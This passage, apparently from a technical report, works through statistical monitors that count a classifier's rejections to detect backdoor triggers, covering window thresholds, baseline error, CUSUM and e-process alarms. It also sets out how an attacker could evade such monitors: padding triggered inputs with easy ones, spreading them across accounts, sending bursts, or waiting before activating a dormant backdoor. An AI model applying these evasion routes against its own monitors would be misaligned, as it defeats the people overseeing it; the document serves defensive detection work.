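The operator first chooses α, the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm in one window. (Here α applies to whole windows, not to single inputs as in conformal calibration.) If the rule rejects each clean input with the same probability r0, independently of the others, the number of rejections X in a window follows a binomial distribution. The threshold is the smallest c for which

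P(X ≥ c) = Σ C(n, k) r0ᵏ (1 − r0)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≤ α

The sum runs from k = c to k = n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of n. The NIST statistics handbook page *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?* uses the same model for defective items from a production line. The monitor's *power* is the probability that a window raises an alarm during an attack. It equals the same sum with the new rejection rate, r1, in place of r0.

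When r1 is 5.85%, a window of 1,000 inputs contains 58.5 rejections on average, compared with 50 without an attack. Suppose α is 0.001. Without an attack, the probability of 73 or more rejections is 0.00101, which is just over α. The threshold is therefore 74, which has a false-alarm probability of 0.00065. Under attack, the count reaches 74 in about 2.5% of windows.

### How long the window must be

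NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives an approximate formula for the number of inputs that achieves a chosen power:

n ≥ [ (z₁√(r0(1 − r0)) + z₂√(r1(1 − r1))) / (r1 − r0) ]²

A standard normal variable exceeds z₁ with probability α and z₂ with probability one minus the power. For α = 0.001 and 90% power, z₁ is 3.09 and z₂ is 1.28. In the example, the numerator is 0.974 and the denominator is 0.0085, so n is about 13,100. About 131 of those inputs carry the trigger, and the rule accepts 13 of these. The table repeats the calculation for other trigger shares.

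| Trigger share (π) | Inputs needed | Triggered inputs among them | Triggered inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 3 |
| 2% | 3,400 | 68 | 7 |
| 1% | 13,100 | 131 | 13 |
| 0.5% | 51,400 | 257 | 26 |
| 0.1% | 1,260,000 | 1,260 | 126 |

Halving π roughly quadruples n, because the extra rejections grow in proportion to πn while the chance variation grows with √n. The longer window contains twice as many triggered inputs, so an attacker who uses the trigger less often can get more triggered inputs past the rule before the alarm. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is rough for short windows. For π = 5%, the exact power with 600 inputs is nearer 85%.

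A lower baseline rejection rate greatly reduces the number of inputs needed. If the rule rejected 1% of clean inputs and still caught 90% of triggered ones, the formula would give about 2,900 inputs instead of 13,100.

If the rule never rejects a triggered input, the rejection rate falls only from 5% to 4.95%. A monitor that checks for both rises and falls, splitting α between them, needs about 4.0 million inputs to detect this drop, and by then the classifier has accepted about 40,000 triggered inputs. If the operator instead counts scores below a higher cut-off, and half of clean inputs but no triggered inputs score below it, n drops to about 209,000 inputs, of which 2,090 are triggered.

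Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) describe the closest published monitor in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*. They took an image classifier with a reject option and used 49,000 clean images to set ten cut-offs, each with a lower limit on coverage. If coverage in a new window falls below several of these limits, that is a sign that the inputs have changed. Using ten cut-offs helped because, in a window of unfamiliar images, coverage stayed above its limit at the 90% level but fell well below its limits at lower levels, most clearly around 40%.

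With windows of 50 images, the method's AUROC was above 90% on all three networks tested. Because it stores only the cut-offs and limits, it took about half a millisecond per window with a simulated reference set of a million images, compared with 95 seconds for the best competing method.

These results provide little evidence about attacks with a small trigger share. Bar-Shalom and colleagues altered or replaced every image in a shifted window, whereas at π = 1% a window of 50 contains a triggered input less than half the time. None of the shifts involved a backdoor, and the method detects only drops in coverage, so it would miss a backdoor that makes the classifier more confident. Its alarm also uses a t-test that treats the results at the ten cut-offs as independent observations, although they come from the same images, so the real false-alarm rate may differ from the nominal significance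 level. A single cut-off with a binomial threshold avoids that problem.

### Testing one window after another

Even a small false-alarm probability per window leads to regular false alarms when a classifier handles many inputs. At 100,000 inputs a day and 1,000 inputs per window, the monitor runs 100 tests a day. With a false-alarm probability of α = 0.001 per window, it raises a false alarm about every ten days, and the probability of at least one in a month is 95%. The exact threshold of 74 is slightly stricter and gives a false alarm about every 15 days.

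It is therefore more useful to choose an acceptable time between false alarms and calculate α from it. Longer windows produce fewer false alarms at a given α because there are fewer windows in the same period. With windows of 13,100 inputs, α = 0.001 gives one false alarm about every 130 days. Reducing that to one a year, with 90% power against the same attack, takes windows of about 14,700 inputs and an α of about 0.0004.

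The threshold must also change with the window's length. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Raj Shekhar Singh (2026) ran several common monitors on census data once a day for 30 simulated days on which nothing had changed. One of them, the population stability index, compares a feature's histogram with a reference histogram and raises an alarm above 0.2, whatever the sample size. Because chance variation alone was enough to cross this fixed limit in small samples, it raised alarms on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150 and on fewer than two with 200.

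Singh also concludes that a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides α by the number of tests, greatly reduced false alarms in the other monitors. The paper's detailed results don't support this, because they list the same number of false alarms with and without the correction. The correction also didn't account for testing on 30 separate days, because it divided α only by the number of features.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes detection slower and less reliable. In *KAISEN* (2026), a study of monitors for medical risk models, doubling the alarm threshold lengthened the average time between false alarms from 10 windows to 52. Detections fell from 41 to 38 out of 48 runs, and the average delay in the detected runs rose from 1.46 windows to 2.87, so a degraded model scored about 3,400 patients before the alarm instead of 1,800. *KAISEN* recommends no default threshold and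 advises setting a target for false alarms in advance, using data from the population where the model will run.

### Short, long and overlapping windows

The best window length depends on the attack. The table compares two lengths at 100,000 inputs a day, with r0 = 5% and s = 90%. The delays are approximate averages, measured from the start of the attack, which may fall partway through a window.

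| Window | Alarm at | Time between false alarms | Delay at π = 10% | Delay at π = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 inputs | 74 rejections | 15 days | 800 inputs | 41,000 inputs |
| 13,100 inputs | 734 rejections | 130 days | 7,500 inputs | 17,000 inputs |

The short window detects the heavy attack much sooner. It is slower to detect the light attack, which crosses the threshold only when a window happens to contain unusually many rejections. It also raises more false alarms.

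An operator who doesn't know π can run both and respond to an alarm from either. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide to monitoring error rates in online services, similarly recommends combining urgent alerts based on one-hour and six-hour windows with a routine ticket based on a three-day window. Google's thresholds are multiples of a tolerable error rate and do not control how often false alarms occur by chance, so someone counting rejections would also have to divide the permitted false alarms between the windows.

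Google pairs each long window with a short one a twelfth as long and alerts only while both are above the threshold, so that the alert ends soon after the problem does. In its example, errors stop after ten minutes. The five-minute average falls below the threshold within five minutes, while the one-hour average stays above it for an hour. For rejections, requiring both counts to cross a strict threshold would miss a light attack, because the short window's count rarely crosses it at π = 1%. The short count is more useful for judging whether an attack that has already raised an alarm is continuing.

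Google also advises against the popular setting of requiring the error rate to stay high for some time before raising an alert. In its example, every request fails for five minutes out of every ten. The timer restarts after each burst, so a rule that requires ten minutes of high errors never raises an alert. Someone sending triggered inputs in bursts could avoid an alert in the same way.

Separate windows can also miss a burst that crosses a boundary. If a burst adds 40 rejections, 20 at the end of one window and 20 at the start of the next, both counts may stay below the threshold of 74. A monitor can avoid this by moving the window forward one input at a time and counting rejections among the latest 1,000 inputs each time. It can then also raise an alarm as soon as the count reaches the threshold.

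Moving the window creates many more chances for a false alarm, although neighbouring windows share most of their inputs and so aren't independent tests. The largest count in any such window is called the *scan statistic*. Amărioarei (2012), in *Approximation for the distribution of extremes of one dependent stationary sequences*, gives a practical way to calculate its distribution:

P(no alarm in L × n inputs) ≈ (2q₁ − q₂) / [1 + q₁ − q₂ + 2(q₁ − q₂)²]ᴸ⁻¹

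Here q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of no alarm in 2n and 3n inputs, respectively. These shorter stretches are enough because windows that share no inputs are independent.

In one of Amărioarei's examples, each of 90 trials has a 5% probability of producing an event. The probability that at least one nine-trial window contains four or more events is 2.0% for overlapping windows and about 0.6% for ten separate windows. The difference is greater for long windows. With windows of 1,000 inputs and an alarm at 74 rejections, a standard approximation gives about one false alarm every two days for overlapping windows, compared with one every 15 days for separate windows. The operator must therefore raise the threshold to offset the extra false alarms, which loses some of the detection speed gained by overlapping the windows.

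### Error in the baseline

These thresholds are calculated as if the operator knows r0, but in practice the operator estimates it from m clean inputs. If the true rate is 5% and m is 1,000, the estimate has a standard error of 0.69 percentage points, nearly as large as the 0.85-point rise from the attack.

If the rule happens to reject 43 of the 1,000 clean inputs, the operator sets the threshold for windows of 1,000 at 65. The actual false-alarm probability is then about 2% per window, or two false alarms a day. If the rule rejects 57, the threshold is 82, and false alarms occur less than once in two years. The chance of detecting the attack in one window also falls, from 2.5% to about 0.2%. About one baseline in three is at least this far off. Monitoring more windows does not average out the error, because every later window uses the same threshold.

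Factories have long faced the same problem. An operator's actual baseline gives one average time between false alarms, which *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) distinguishes from the average over all the baselines the operator might have collected. If each window has probability p₀ of a false alarm under the threshold in use, the average wait for one is 1/p₀ windows. A few baselines that produce very cautious thresholds can raise the overall average while many others still lead to frequent false alarms. The review describes a stricter requirement that a large share of possible baselines, such as 90%, give an acceptable wait. It finds no minimum baseline size that suits every monitor. For charts of single measurements, one study recommended at least 300 observations, and another managed with about 40 by correcting the threshold.

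Rare events require a larger baseline. *The Unconditional Performance of Control Charts for Zero-Inflated Processes with Estimated Parameters* (2024) simulated counts that are zero unusually often. Almost every case required more than 1,000 baseline observations, and in some even 5,000 were too few. A small baseline might contain only zeros, which can also happen with a strict rejection rule. If the rejection rate on clean inputs, r0, is 0.1%, a baseline of 1,000 clean inputs has a 37% chance of containing no rejections.

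One remedy is to compare each window with the baseline as two samples. If there are x rejections in the window and y in the baseline, the test statistic is

z = (x/n − y/m) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m) )

where p is the rejection rate in the two samples combined. With a baseline only as long as the window, the variance doubles, and so does the number of inputs needed. A baseline ten times as long adds only about 10%. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) used this test on a system that reuses stored answers to customers' questions. It compared eight successive chunks of data with the rate at which stored answers had been correct earlier. For one company, whose rate had shifted, the test raised an alarm at the fifth chunk. For another, whose rate was stable, it raised none. Two companies are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and the method needed correct labels, which a count of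 rejections does not.

The operator can also raise the threshold in case the baseline estimate is too low by chance. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) simulates many alternative baselines from the estimated one and chooses a threshold that keeps the promised false-alarm rate in, for example, 90% of applications. For a single rejection rate, the operator can more simply set the threshold from an upper confidence limit on r0. With 50 rejections among 1,000 clean inputs, the 90% limit is 5.88%, which is above the 5.85% rate during the attack, so no window length could reliably detect the attack. With 100,000 clean inputs, the limit is 5.09%, and a window of about 16,500 inputs is enough.

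*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) combines this allowance with a limit on false alarms over the whole monitoring period. Its monitor, built for classifiers that screen content for safety, estimates event rates from the first 2,000 items. It then draws plausible values of those rates and, for each draw, replays the 2,000 items to simulate ten streams of 19,000 items, making 4,000 streams in total. It accepts a set of thresholds only if a small enough share of the draws leads to any false alarm. This procedure can also work for rejections, but the first 2,000 items must be free of attacks.

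If the attack was already under way when the operator recorded the baseline, the estimate of r0 includes its effect. In the example, the operator would measure 5.85%, and the rate would stay there while the attack continued unchanged. If the trigger was half as common in the baseline as it is later, the visible change is half as large and the monitor needs about four times as many inputs. A baseline that follows recent traffic has a similar weakness, because an attacker who increases π slowly can raise the baseline along with it.

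Measuring the baseline rejection rate on a saved set of trusted clean inputs keeps attack inputs out of it, although the saved inputs may no longer resemble the live ones. A monitor that checks for both rises and falls in the rejection rate may also detect when an attack included in the baseline stops, since the rate then falls by 0.85 points.

### Inputs that arrive in groups

The binomial threshold also assumes independent inputs. Suppose a camera photographs each road sign ten times as the car approaches, and the rule makes the same decision on all ten pictures. A window of 1,000 pictures then contains only 100 separate decisions. The average number of rejected pictures is still 50, but its standard deviation rises from 6.9 to about 22. The count passes the threshold of 74 if the rule rejects at least eight signs, which has a probability of about 13%. At 100 windows a day, the monitor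 would raise about 13 false alarms daily.

The best solution is to count each sign once. If it is less obvious which observations belong together, the operator can divide a long clean log into consecutive windows and measure how much their counts vary. Setting α at 0.001 this way takes well over 1,000 windows. *Scan statistic tail probability assessment based on process covariance and window size* (2013) provides a calculation for overlapping windows when the operator knows how strongly observations are correlated. None of these methods deals with a baseline that changes with the season.

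Arunkumar and colleagues built a maintenance monitor that was meant to send at most 5% of a healthy machine's sensor windows to a human. Successive windows from one machine are related, and the monitor's decisions also depend on which earlier windows it accepted. Thresholds that treated each window separately missed the target. When they instead chose thresholds using 50 complete machine histories, the monitor sent an average of between 2.1% and 3.4% of windows from new machines to a human. This improvement depended on the new machines behaving like those used for calibration. With a different operating pattern, the rate reached 6.1% in one of the repeated tests.

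### Separate counts by user or predicted class

Counting rejections separately for each user can detect a concentrated attack much earlier. Suppose 100 users each send 1,000 inputs a day and all the triggered inputs come from one of them, whose rejection rate is then 90%. To allow for 100 separate tests, the operator divides α = 0.001 by 100. For windows of 20 inputs, this gives a threshold of eight rejections, and the attacker causes about 18. The alarm comes after about 20 of the attacker's inputs, while an overall count would need 13,100 inputs from all users.

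If the attacker instead spreads the inputs evenly over 100 accounts, separate counts take longer to detect the backdoor. Each account has a trigger share of 1% and a stricter α, so its count needs about 21,000 inputs, or three weeks of traffic. The overall count needs 13,100 inputs, which arrive in about three hours. The operator should therefore keep both separate and overall counts. In very small groups, a single event can also change the rate sharply. Google gives the example of a service with ten requests an hour, where one failure means an hourly error rate of 10%. Its remedies include combining related services and using longer windows.

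Counts by predicted class are useful when a backdoor has a single target class. Suppose the classifier assigns 10% of clean inputs to that class, and the rule rejects 5% of those. Rejections with that predicted class then make up 0.5% of all inputs. If the classifier assigns every triggered input to the target class before the rule is applied, the attack raises this share to about 1.4%. The monitor then needs only about 2,600 inputs for 90% power, even after dividing α among ten classes.

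A monitor that counts rejections separately for each predicted class should divide each count by the total number of inputs in the window, not by the number assigned to that class, because the attack also changes how many inputs each class receives. The log must also include a predicted class for each rejected input. Counting by class helps less if the trigger sends inputs to many classes.

A class count can also narrow the problem to one class. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) points out that if a defender has correctly identified the target class, predictions of other classes can still be trusted. The operator could then examine the suspicious class with a method such as SCAn, which *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022) describes. SCAn tests whether the inputs assigned to a class form two distinct groups, as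 they might if some carry a trigger. The same paper shows that the groups are hard to distinguish when the backdoor's task closely resembles the normal one. A count alone cannot separate them, a limitation that *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) noted for batch tests in general.

### Attacks too slow for the window

For any fixed window there is an attack rate below which the monitor has little power. Luo (2026), in *Whetstones*, calculated this minimum for a program that looks for malware by counting unusual events on a computer. About 2.7% of ordinary events look unusual, compared with about 9% of the malware's. The number of malware events needed for detection is

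N* = (z₁ + z₂)² q(1 − q) / Δ²

where q is the ordinary rate and Δ is the difference between the two rates. With a false-alarm probability of one in a million and 90% power, N* is about 240. A window of W seconds contains that many events only if the malware produces at least N*/W per second, which is 0.8 for a five-minute window and 0.27 for a 15-minute one. In one of Luo's experiments the windows held about 352 events, and the count was about seven standard deviations above normal, as the formula predicts.

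With windows of 1,000 inputs, r0 = 5% and s = 90%, the classifier's monitor reaches 90% power only if the trigger share π is at least about 4%. Power falls gradually below that share, and at π = 1%, one window in 40 still raises an alarm by chance. At π = 0.1%, alarms come about every ten days instead of every 15, so an operator used to false alarms would have little reason to treat a new one differently.

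Luo shows that slowing down does not reduce N*, because the calculation counts only the malware's own events. The malware takes longer to reach 240 events but also longer to finish its task. Waiting helps it only because each fixed window starts from zero, so Luo proposes adding up the evidence over time instead, as CUSUM and e-processes do. An attacker who sends inputs to a shared classifier gains more from waiting, because clean inputs keep arriving. Slowing down therefore also lowers π, and the number of triggered inputs needed for detection rises in proportion to 1/π. Luo finds the same effect for malware that hides among harmless events of its own. If it produces ten times as many events in total, the window must be ten times as long.

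*Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples* (Smirnov, 2024) considers a coin that lands heads with a known probability p above one half, and an attacker who sees the recorded tosses and then reverses some of them. Smirnov proved that a test of the average result is reliable, given enough tosses, if the attacker reverses more than a fraction 2(1 − p) of them. If heads stands for an accepted input and p is 95%, the limit is 10%. An attacker who changes exactly 10% could turn every rejection into an acceptance and an equal number of acceptances into rejections, which leaves the count unchanged. If the attacker changes at least 11%, the proof requires about 138,000 tosses to keep the probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed attack each below one in a thousand.

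Smirnov also found that changes chosen after seeing the data are much harder to detect than changes chosen beforehand. That result is for normally distributed measurements, so it fits a log of scores better than a count of rejections.

An attacker who can only send inputs to a classifier can't edit its log, but can keep the rejection rate from rising by padding triggered inputs with easy ones that the rule never rejects. Suppose the attacker sends 17 easy inputs with each triggered one. These 18 inputs cause 0.9 rejections on average, or 5%, so the overall rate does not change. The number of rejections per day still rises. With 1,000 triggered inputs and their padding added to the usual 100,000 clean inputs, the classifier receives 118,000 inputs and rejects about 5,900 instead of 5,000. An operator who also tracks daily rejections could notice the increase, unless ordinary traffic causes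 changes as large.

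## Alarms that accumulate evidence over time

A monitor that counts rejections in separate windows discards its evidence at the end of each window. Suppose each of ten windows of 1,000 inputs contains 58 rejections. Every count is well below the alarm threshold of 74, but the total of 580 is 3.7 standard deviations above the 500 expected from clean inputs. Luo's remedy, adding up the evidence over time, also works for rejections.

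### Page's CUSUM

E. S. Page introduced the standard method, the *CUSUM* (short for "cumulative sum"), in 1954. It scores each decision by the logarithm of a ratio: how probable the decision is during an attack, divided by how probable it is without one. In the running example (r0 = 5%, s = 90%), a trigger share of π = 1% raises the rejection rate to r1 = 5.85%. With natural logarithms, the scores are

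- for a rejection, log(r1/r0) = log(0.0585/0.05) = +0.157;
- for a non-rejection, log((1 − r1)/(1 − r0)) = log(0.9415/0.95) = −0.0090.

One rejection therefore raises the sum by as much as about 17.5 non-rejections lower it. The sum drifts down on clean inputs, which produce 19 non-rejections per rejection, and drifts up during the attack, when there are only about 16 per rejection.

The monitor keeps a running total W, which starts at zero. If ℓ is the score of the latest decision, the update is

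W ← max(0, W + ℓ)

and the monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. The reset at zero matters because an attacker can wait. Without it, a million clean inputs would take the sum down to about −688, and the attack would need some 950,000 more inputs just to bring it back to zero.

The same monitor can work in units of rejections. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) describes a version that adds 1 for each event, subtracts a constant k for every observation, and resets to zero whenever the total would become negative. Here the events are rejections and k is 0.054, a rate between the normal 5% and the attack's 5.85%. A threshold of h = 6.5 corresponds to about 39 rejections more than that rate would produce.

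Hospitals have long had a CUSUM for yes-or-no outcomes. The version in *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) scores whether each patient had a bad outcome within a set number of days and can adjust for how ill the patient was. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) generalises that adjustment to check a classifier's stated probabilities against what happened. An operator could apply the adjustment to rejections when the normal rejection rate differs between known conditions. Suppose the rule rejects 2% of clean signs by day and 15% at night, and the monitor looks for a doubling of the odds of rejection. A rejection then adds 0.67 to the CUSUM by day and 0.55 at night, while a non-rejection subtracts 0.02 by day and 0.14 at night.

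The last reset before an alarm also estimates when the attack began, so the operator knows where in the log to look. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, used a CUSUM this way on a language model's outputs, tracking how uncertain the model was about each next word fragment as it read a prompt. Their test had 1,012 harmless prompts and 1,012 that ended in text meant to defeat the model's safety training. On LLaMA-2-7B, the AUROC was 88%, and 79.6% of the alarms came inside the attack text, compared with 17% to 46% for detectors that averaged over windows. Each stream was a single prompt, and none involved a backdoor. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also chose their thresholds using labelled attacks, which an operator waiting for a first attack doesn't have.

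### Average run length and detection delay

The *average run length* is the mean number of inputs before a false alarm when no attack takes place. It is easy to make it long by raising the threshold, so a fair comparison of monitors fixes the average run length and asks which one detects an attack soonest. No monitor is best for every possible starting time, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, explains. In 1971 Lorden therefore proposed judging a monitor by its worst case:

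worst delay = the largest value, over all starting times and all possible earlier inputs, of the mean delay given those inputs

For the CUSUM, the worst earlier inputs are those that leave W at zero when the attack begins.

Lorden proved that the CUSUM comes close to the smallest possible worst delay when the average run length is very long. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it achieves the minimum exactly. According to *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* (2016), the proof finds a lower limit on the delay of any stopping rule, then shows that the CUSUM reaches it. Xie, Zou and colleagues note in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) that the exact result holds for a slightly modified version, which applies the reset just before adding each new score. The theorem assumes independent inputs and known rates before and after the change, but an operator rarely knows the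 rate after the change.

Lorden's criterion is also pessimistic, since an attacker who cannot see W cannot choose the worst moment. Moshe Pollak's alternative criterion takes the worst starting time but averages over the earlier inputs, given that no alarm has yet occurred. The CUSUM is nearly optimal under that criterion too, although *Quickest Change Detection with a Censoring Sensor in the Minimax Setting* (2014) lists finding the exactly optimal monitor as an open problem.

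A threshold of log(1,000,000), or 13.8, guarantees an average run length of at least a million clean inputs. The score for each input is the logarithm of a probability ratio, which is 1.17 for a rejection and 0.991 for a non-rejection. Over clean inputs, this ratio averages 0.05 × 1.17 + 0.95 × 0.991 = 1, so the product of the ratios from any starting input onwards also averages 1. If a monitor starts a new product at every input and adds up all the products, the total averages t after t clean inputs. The total therefore takes at least a million clean inputs, on average, to reach a million. The exponential of the CUSUM is the largest of these products, so it cannot reach a million before their total does.

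During the attack, W gains an average of

r1 log(r1/r0) + (1 − r1) log((1 − r1)/(1 − r0))

per input. This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two rates. For π = 1% it is 0.000723, and 13.8/0.000723 gives a delay of about 19,000 inputs. For π = 10%, the rejection rate is 13.5%, the gain is 0.0530 and the delay is about 260 inputs, if the scores are also set for that rate. These are first-order estimates, which become accurate as the threshold grows. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, proved an upper limit that holds at any threshold, and here it gives about 22,000 and 311 inputs.

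The threshold of 13.8 is very conservative. For the CUSUM set for π = 1%, the table uses a finer approximation that accounts for the resets and for the last rejection carrying W past the threshold.

| Threshold h | Mean inputs between false alarms | Delay at π = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 13.8 | 1.5 billion | 17,800 inputs |
| 9.1 | 13 million | 11,200 inputs |
| 6.5 | 1 million | 7,700 inputs |

An operator who wants one false alarm per million inputs could therefore detect the attack in less than half the time by calibrating the threshold to 6.5. The 13,100-input window should be compared with the middle row, because both raise a false alarm about every 130 days at 100,000 inputs a day. The window takes about 17,000 inputs to detect the attack, and the CUSUM takes 11,200. The CUSUM's advantage is larger if the attack is heavier than expected. At π = 10%, it needs about 670 inputs, while the window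 needs about 7,500 because it cannot raise an alarm before it is full.

To calibrate the threshold, the operator needs either an approximation of this kind or a simulation of many clean streams. With yes-or-no data, W can take only certain values, so the operator may not get the exact average run length they want. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence* uses the threshold that gives the shortest average run length above 500, which was usually between 500 and 600. For a jump from 10% to 90%, however, no threshold gave an average run length between 400 and 800.

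The total of all the products, called the *Shiryaev–Roberts* statistic, is also a useful monitor. To update it, the monitor adds 1 and then multiplies the result by the latest ratio. With an alarm threshold of one million and no calibration, it has an average run length of just over a million and detects the π = 1% attack in a little over 8,000 inputs. Shin and colleagues recommend it over the CUSUM when the operator can't calculate a tight threshold. At the same threshold, it has the same guarantee as the CUSUM and never raises an alarm later.

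Very slow attacks remain hard to detect even when an alarm accumulates evidence, because the evidence gained per input shrinks roughly with the square of π. At π = 0.1%, the first-order delay with the threshold of 13.8 is about 1.8 million inputs, or 18 days of traffic. A backdoor that makes the classifier confident is even harder to detect. If the rule rejects no triggered inputs, a CUSUM designed to detect a fall in the rejection rate needs about 5.2 million inputs at π = 1%. Counting scores below a second, higher cut-off, as in the earlier example, reduces that to about 276,000.

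An error in the baseline accumulates in the same way as evidence of an attack. If the true rejection rate on clean inputs is 5.7% and the operator has set r0 at 5%, W drifts upwards without an attack. Even the conservative threshold then gives a false alarm about every 26,000 inputs, or nearly four a day.

### A long wait or a small chance of any false alarm

A monitor can have a long average run length and still be likely to raise a false alarm early. For example, a monitor with a 50% chance of raising an alarm at the first input, and which otherwise raises none until two million inputs have passed, has an average run length of about a million. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore adds limits on the chance of a false alarm by any given time. Thresholds like the one above already provide such a limit. In *Non-partitioned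 e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) state that if such a threshold guarantees an average run length of A, the probability of a false alarm within the first m inputs is at most m/A. For A = 1,000,000, the probability on the first day of 100,000 inputs is at most 10%.

A CUSUM left running will still raise a false alarm eventually. If each alarm means shutting down an important system, the operator may want a stricter guarantee that the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. An *e-process* can provide this. It is a nonnegative quantity whose expected value, if there is no attack, is at most 1 whenever the operator stops. The simplest example is the product of ratios from the first input onwards. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, describe this product as the best evidence for a test between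 two specified hypotheses.

The product behaves like the bankroll of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets, at fair odds, that an attack is under way. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/α or after n inputs, whichever comes first. Since the bets are fair on clean inputs, the expected bankroll on stopping is still 1. If the probability of reaching 1/α within n inputs is P, those cases alone contribute at least P/α to that expected value. So P/α ≤ 1, which means P ≤ α. This holds for every n, which gives *Ville's inequality*:

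P(the e-process ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

When the scores are set for π = 10%, each rejection multiplies the bankroll by 0.135/0.05 = 2.7 and each acceptance by 0.865/0.95 = 0.911.

| Input | Decision | Bankroll |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | accepted | 0.91 |
| 2 | rejected | 2.46 |
| 3 | accepted | 2.24 |
| 4 | rejected | 6.04 |
| 5 | accepted | 5.50 |
| 6 | rejected | 14.86 |
| 7 | rejected | 40.12 |

With α = 5%, the threshold is 20, so the monitor raises an alarm at the seventh input. If the inputs are clean, the probability that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most 5%, however long it runs and however often the operator checks it.

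A valid e-process isn't necessarily useful, since a bankroll that stays at 1 forever satisfies the definition but never raises an alarm. A single product also fails against an attacker who waits before activating the backdoor, because the gambler loses nearly everything while the inputs are clean. After 100 clean inputs with the usual five rejections, the bankroll in the example would be about 0.02.

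The CUSUM solves this by resetting, but that gives the gambler new money without limit, which the guarantee doesn't allow. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, instead divides the original stake among gamblers who start at different times. The one who starts at input τ receives 1/(τ(τ + 1)), and these stakes add up to 1, so the gamblers' combined money is still an e-process. Each input requires one update, which adds the new gambler's stake to the total and then multiplies by the latest ratio.

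Later gamblers start with smaller stakes, so a later attack takes longer to detect. With α = 1% and π = 1%, the first-order delay is about 25,000 inputs for an attack that begins at input 1,000, and about 45,000 for one that begins at input 1,000,000. Saha and Ramdas use stakes that shrink more slowly, which reduces the delay for the later attack to about 34,000 inputs. Under this guarantee, the delay always grows somewhat as the attack starts later, so an attacker with a dormant backdoor can delay detection by waiting to activate it.

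Detection is harder if the operator doesn't know r0 either. A stream with a 5.85% rejection rate might then be an ordinary stream that has always had that rate. On such a stream, the probability that the monitor ever raises an alarm must be at most α. Saha and Ramdas show that a monitor with this guarantee has some chance of never detecting a given attack, so its mean delay is infinite. Their method can still limit the delay with high probability if enough inputs arrived before the attack to estimate the old rate.

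Farran's own monitor also needs no baseline. It ranks each new value among all earlier ones, so the signal fades as more values from after the change are added to the comparison. Farran built it to check predictions against true outcomes, which an operator without labels doesn't have, but its method of dividing the stake also works for rejections.

Many operators need something between the two guarantees, such as a small chance of a false alarm within a year. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) derives thresholds for fixed periods like this. The conservative CUSUM threshold of 13.8 suits this purpose well because its true average run length of 1.5 billion inputs implies a false-alarm probability of about 2.4% in a year of 36.5 million inputs.

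These proofs require only that the probability of rejecting the next clean input never exceeds r0, whatever has happened before, so the inputs don't have to be independent. Repeated photographs of one sign violate even this condition, so the operator still has to count each sign once.

### Attacks at a rate the monitor wasn't set for

The scores depend on r1, so the operator has to guess how heavy the attack will be. A CUSUM set for π = 10% adds 0.993 to W for a rejection and subtracts 0.094 for a non-rejection. W drifts upwards only if the rejection rate is above 8.6%, which requires π above 4.3%. In a lighter attack, W keeps returning to zero and reaches the threshold only through an unusual run of rejections. The table gives approximate delays for monitors calibrated to one false alarm per million inputs.

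| CUSUM set for | Delay at π = 1% | Delay at π = 3% | Delay at π = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| π = 1% | 7,700 | 1,800 | 480 |
| π = 10% | 100,000 | 4,000 | 180 |
| both, run side by side | 8,600 | 2,000 | 190 |

Guessing too high is much worse than guessing too low. The monitor set for 10% takes 13 times as long as the one set for 1% to detect the light attack, while the monitor set for 1% takes less than three times as long as the other to detect the heavy one. Running both requires only a small increase in each threshold, about log 2 = 0.69, so that each monitor allows one false alarm per two million inputs.

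A *mixture* extends this to many rates. Shin and colleagues calculate a Shiryaev–Roberts or CUSUM statistic for each candidate rate, without taking logarithms, and raise an alarm when their weighted average reaches the threshold. An average of valid statistics is also valid, so the guarantee on the average run length still holds. Using the largest statistic instead does not preserve the guarantee in general, because each added rate creates another chance of a false alarm without correcting for it.

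They also give a formula for how much the limit on the delay increases when the operator knows only the range of possible trigger shares. For a range of 1% to 10% and a guaranteed average run length of a million, the main term in that limit is about 39% larger than for a monitor set for exactly the right share.

### Singh's monitor

Singh, whose theorem on attackers who wait for approval appears earlier, proposed a mixture monitor for the period after approval. It watches H trials, each of which may end in a harmful event, and p₀ is the highest event rate that the operator considers normal. If K events have occurred in t trials, the statistic is

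M = average over j of (rⱼ/p₀)ᴷ ((1 − rⱼ)/(1 − p₀))ᵗ⁻ᴷ

where the H candidate rates rⱼ are evenly spaced between p₀ and 1. The system stops permanently when M reaches 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the probability of stopping a system whose event rate never exceeds p₀ is at most α.

The monitor also limits the damage. For H of at least 8, the number of events before the system stops satisfies

K − p₀t ≤ √(½H(log(H/α) + (1 − p₀)/(4p₀))) + 1

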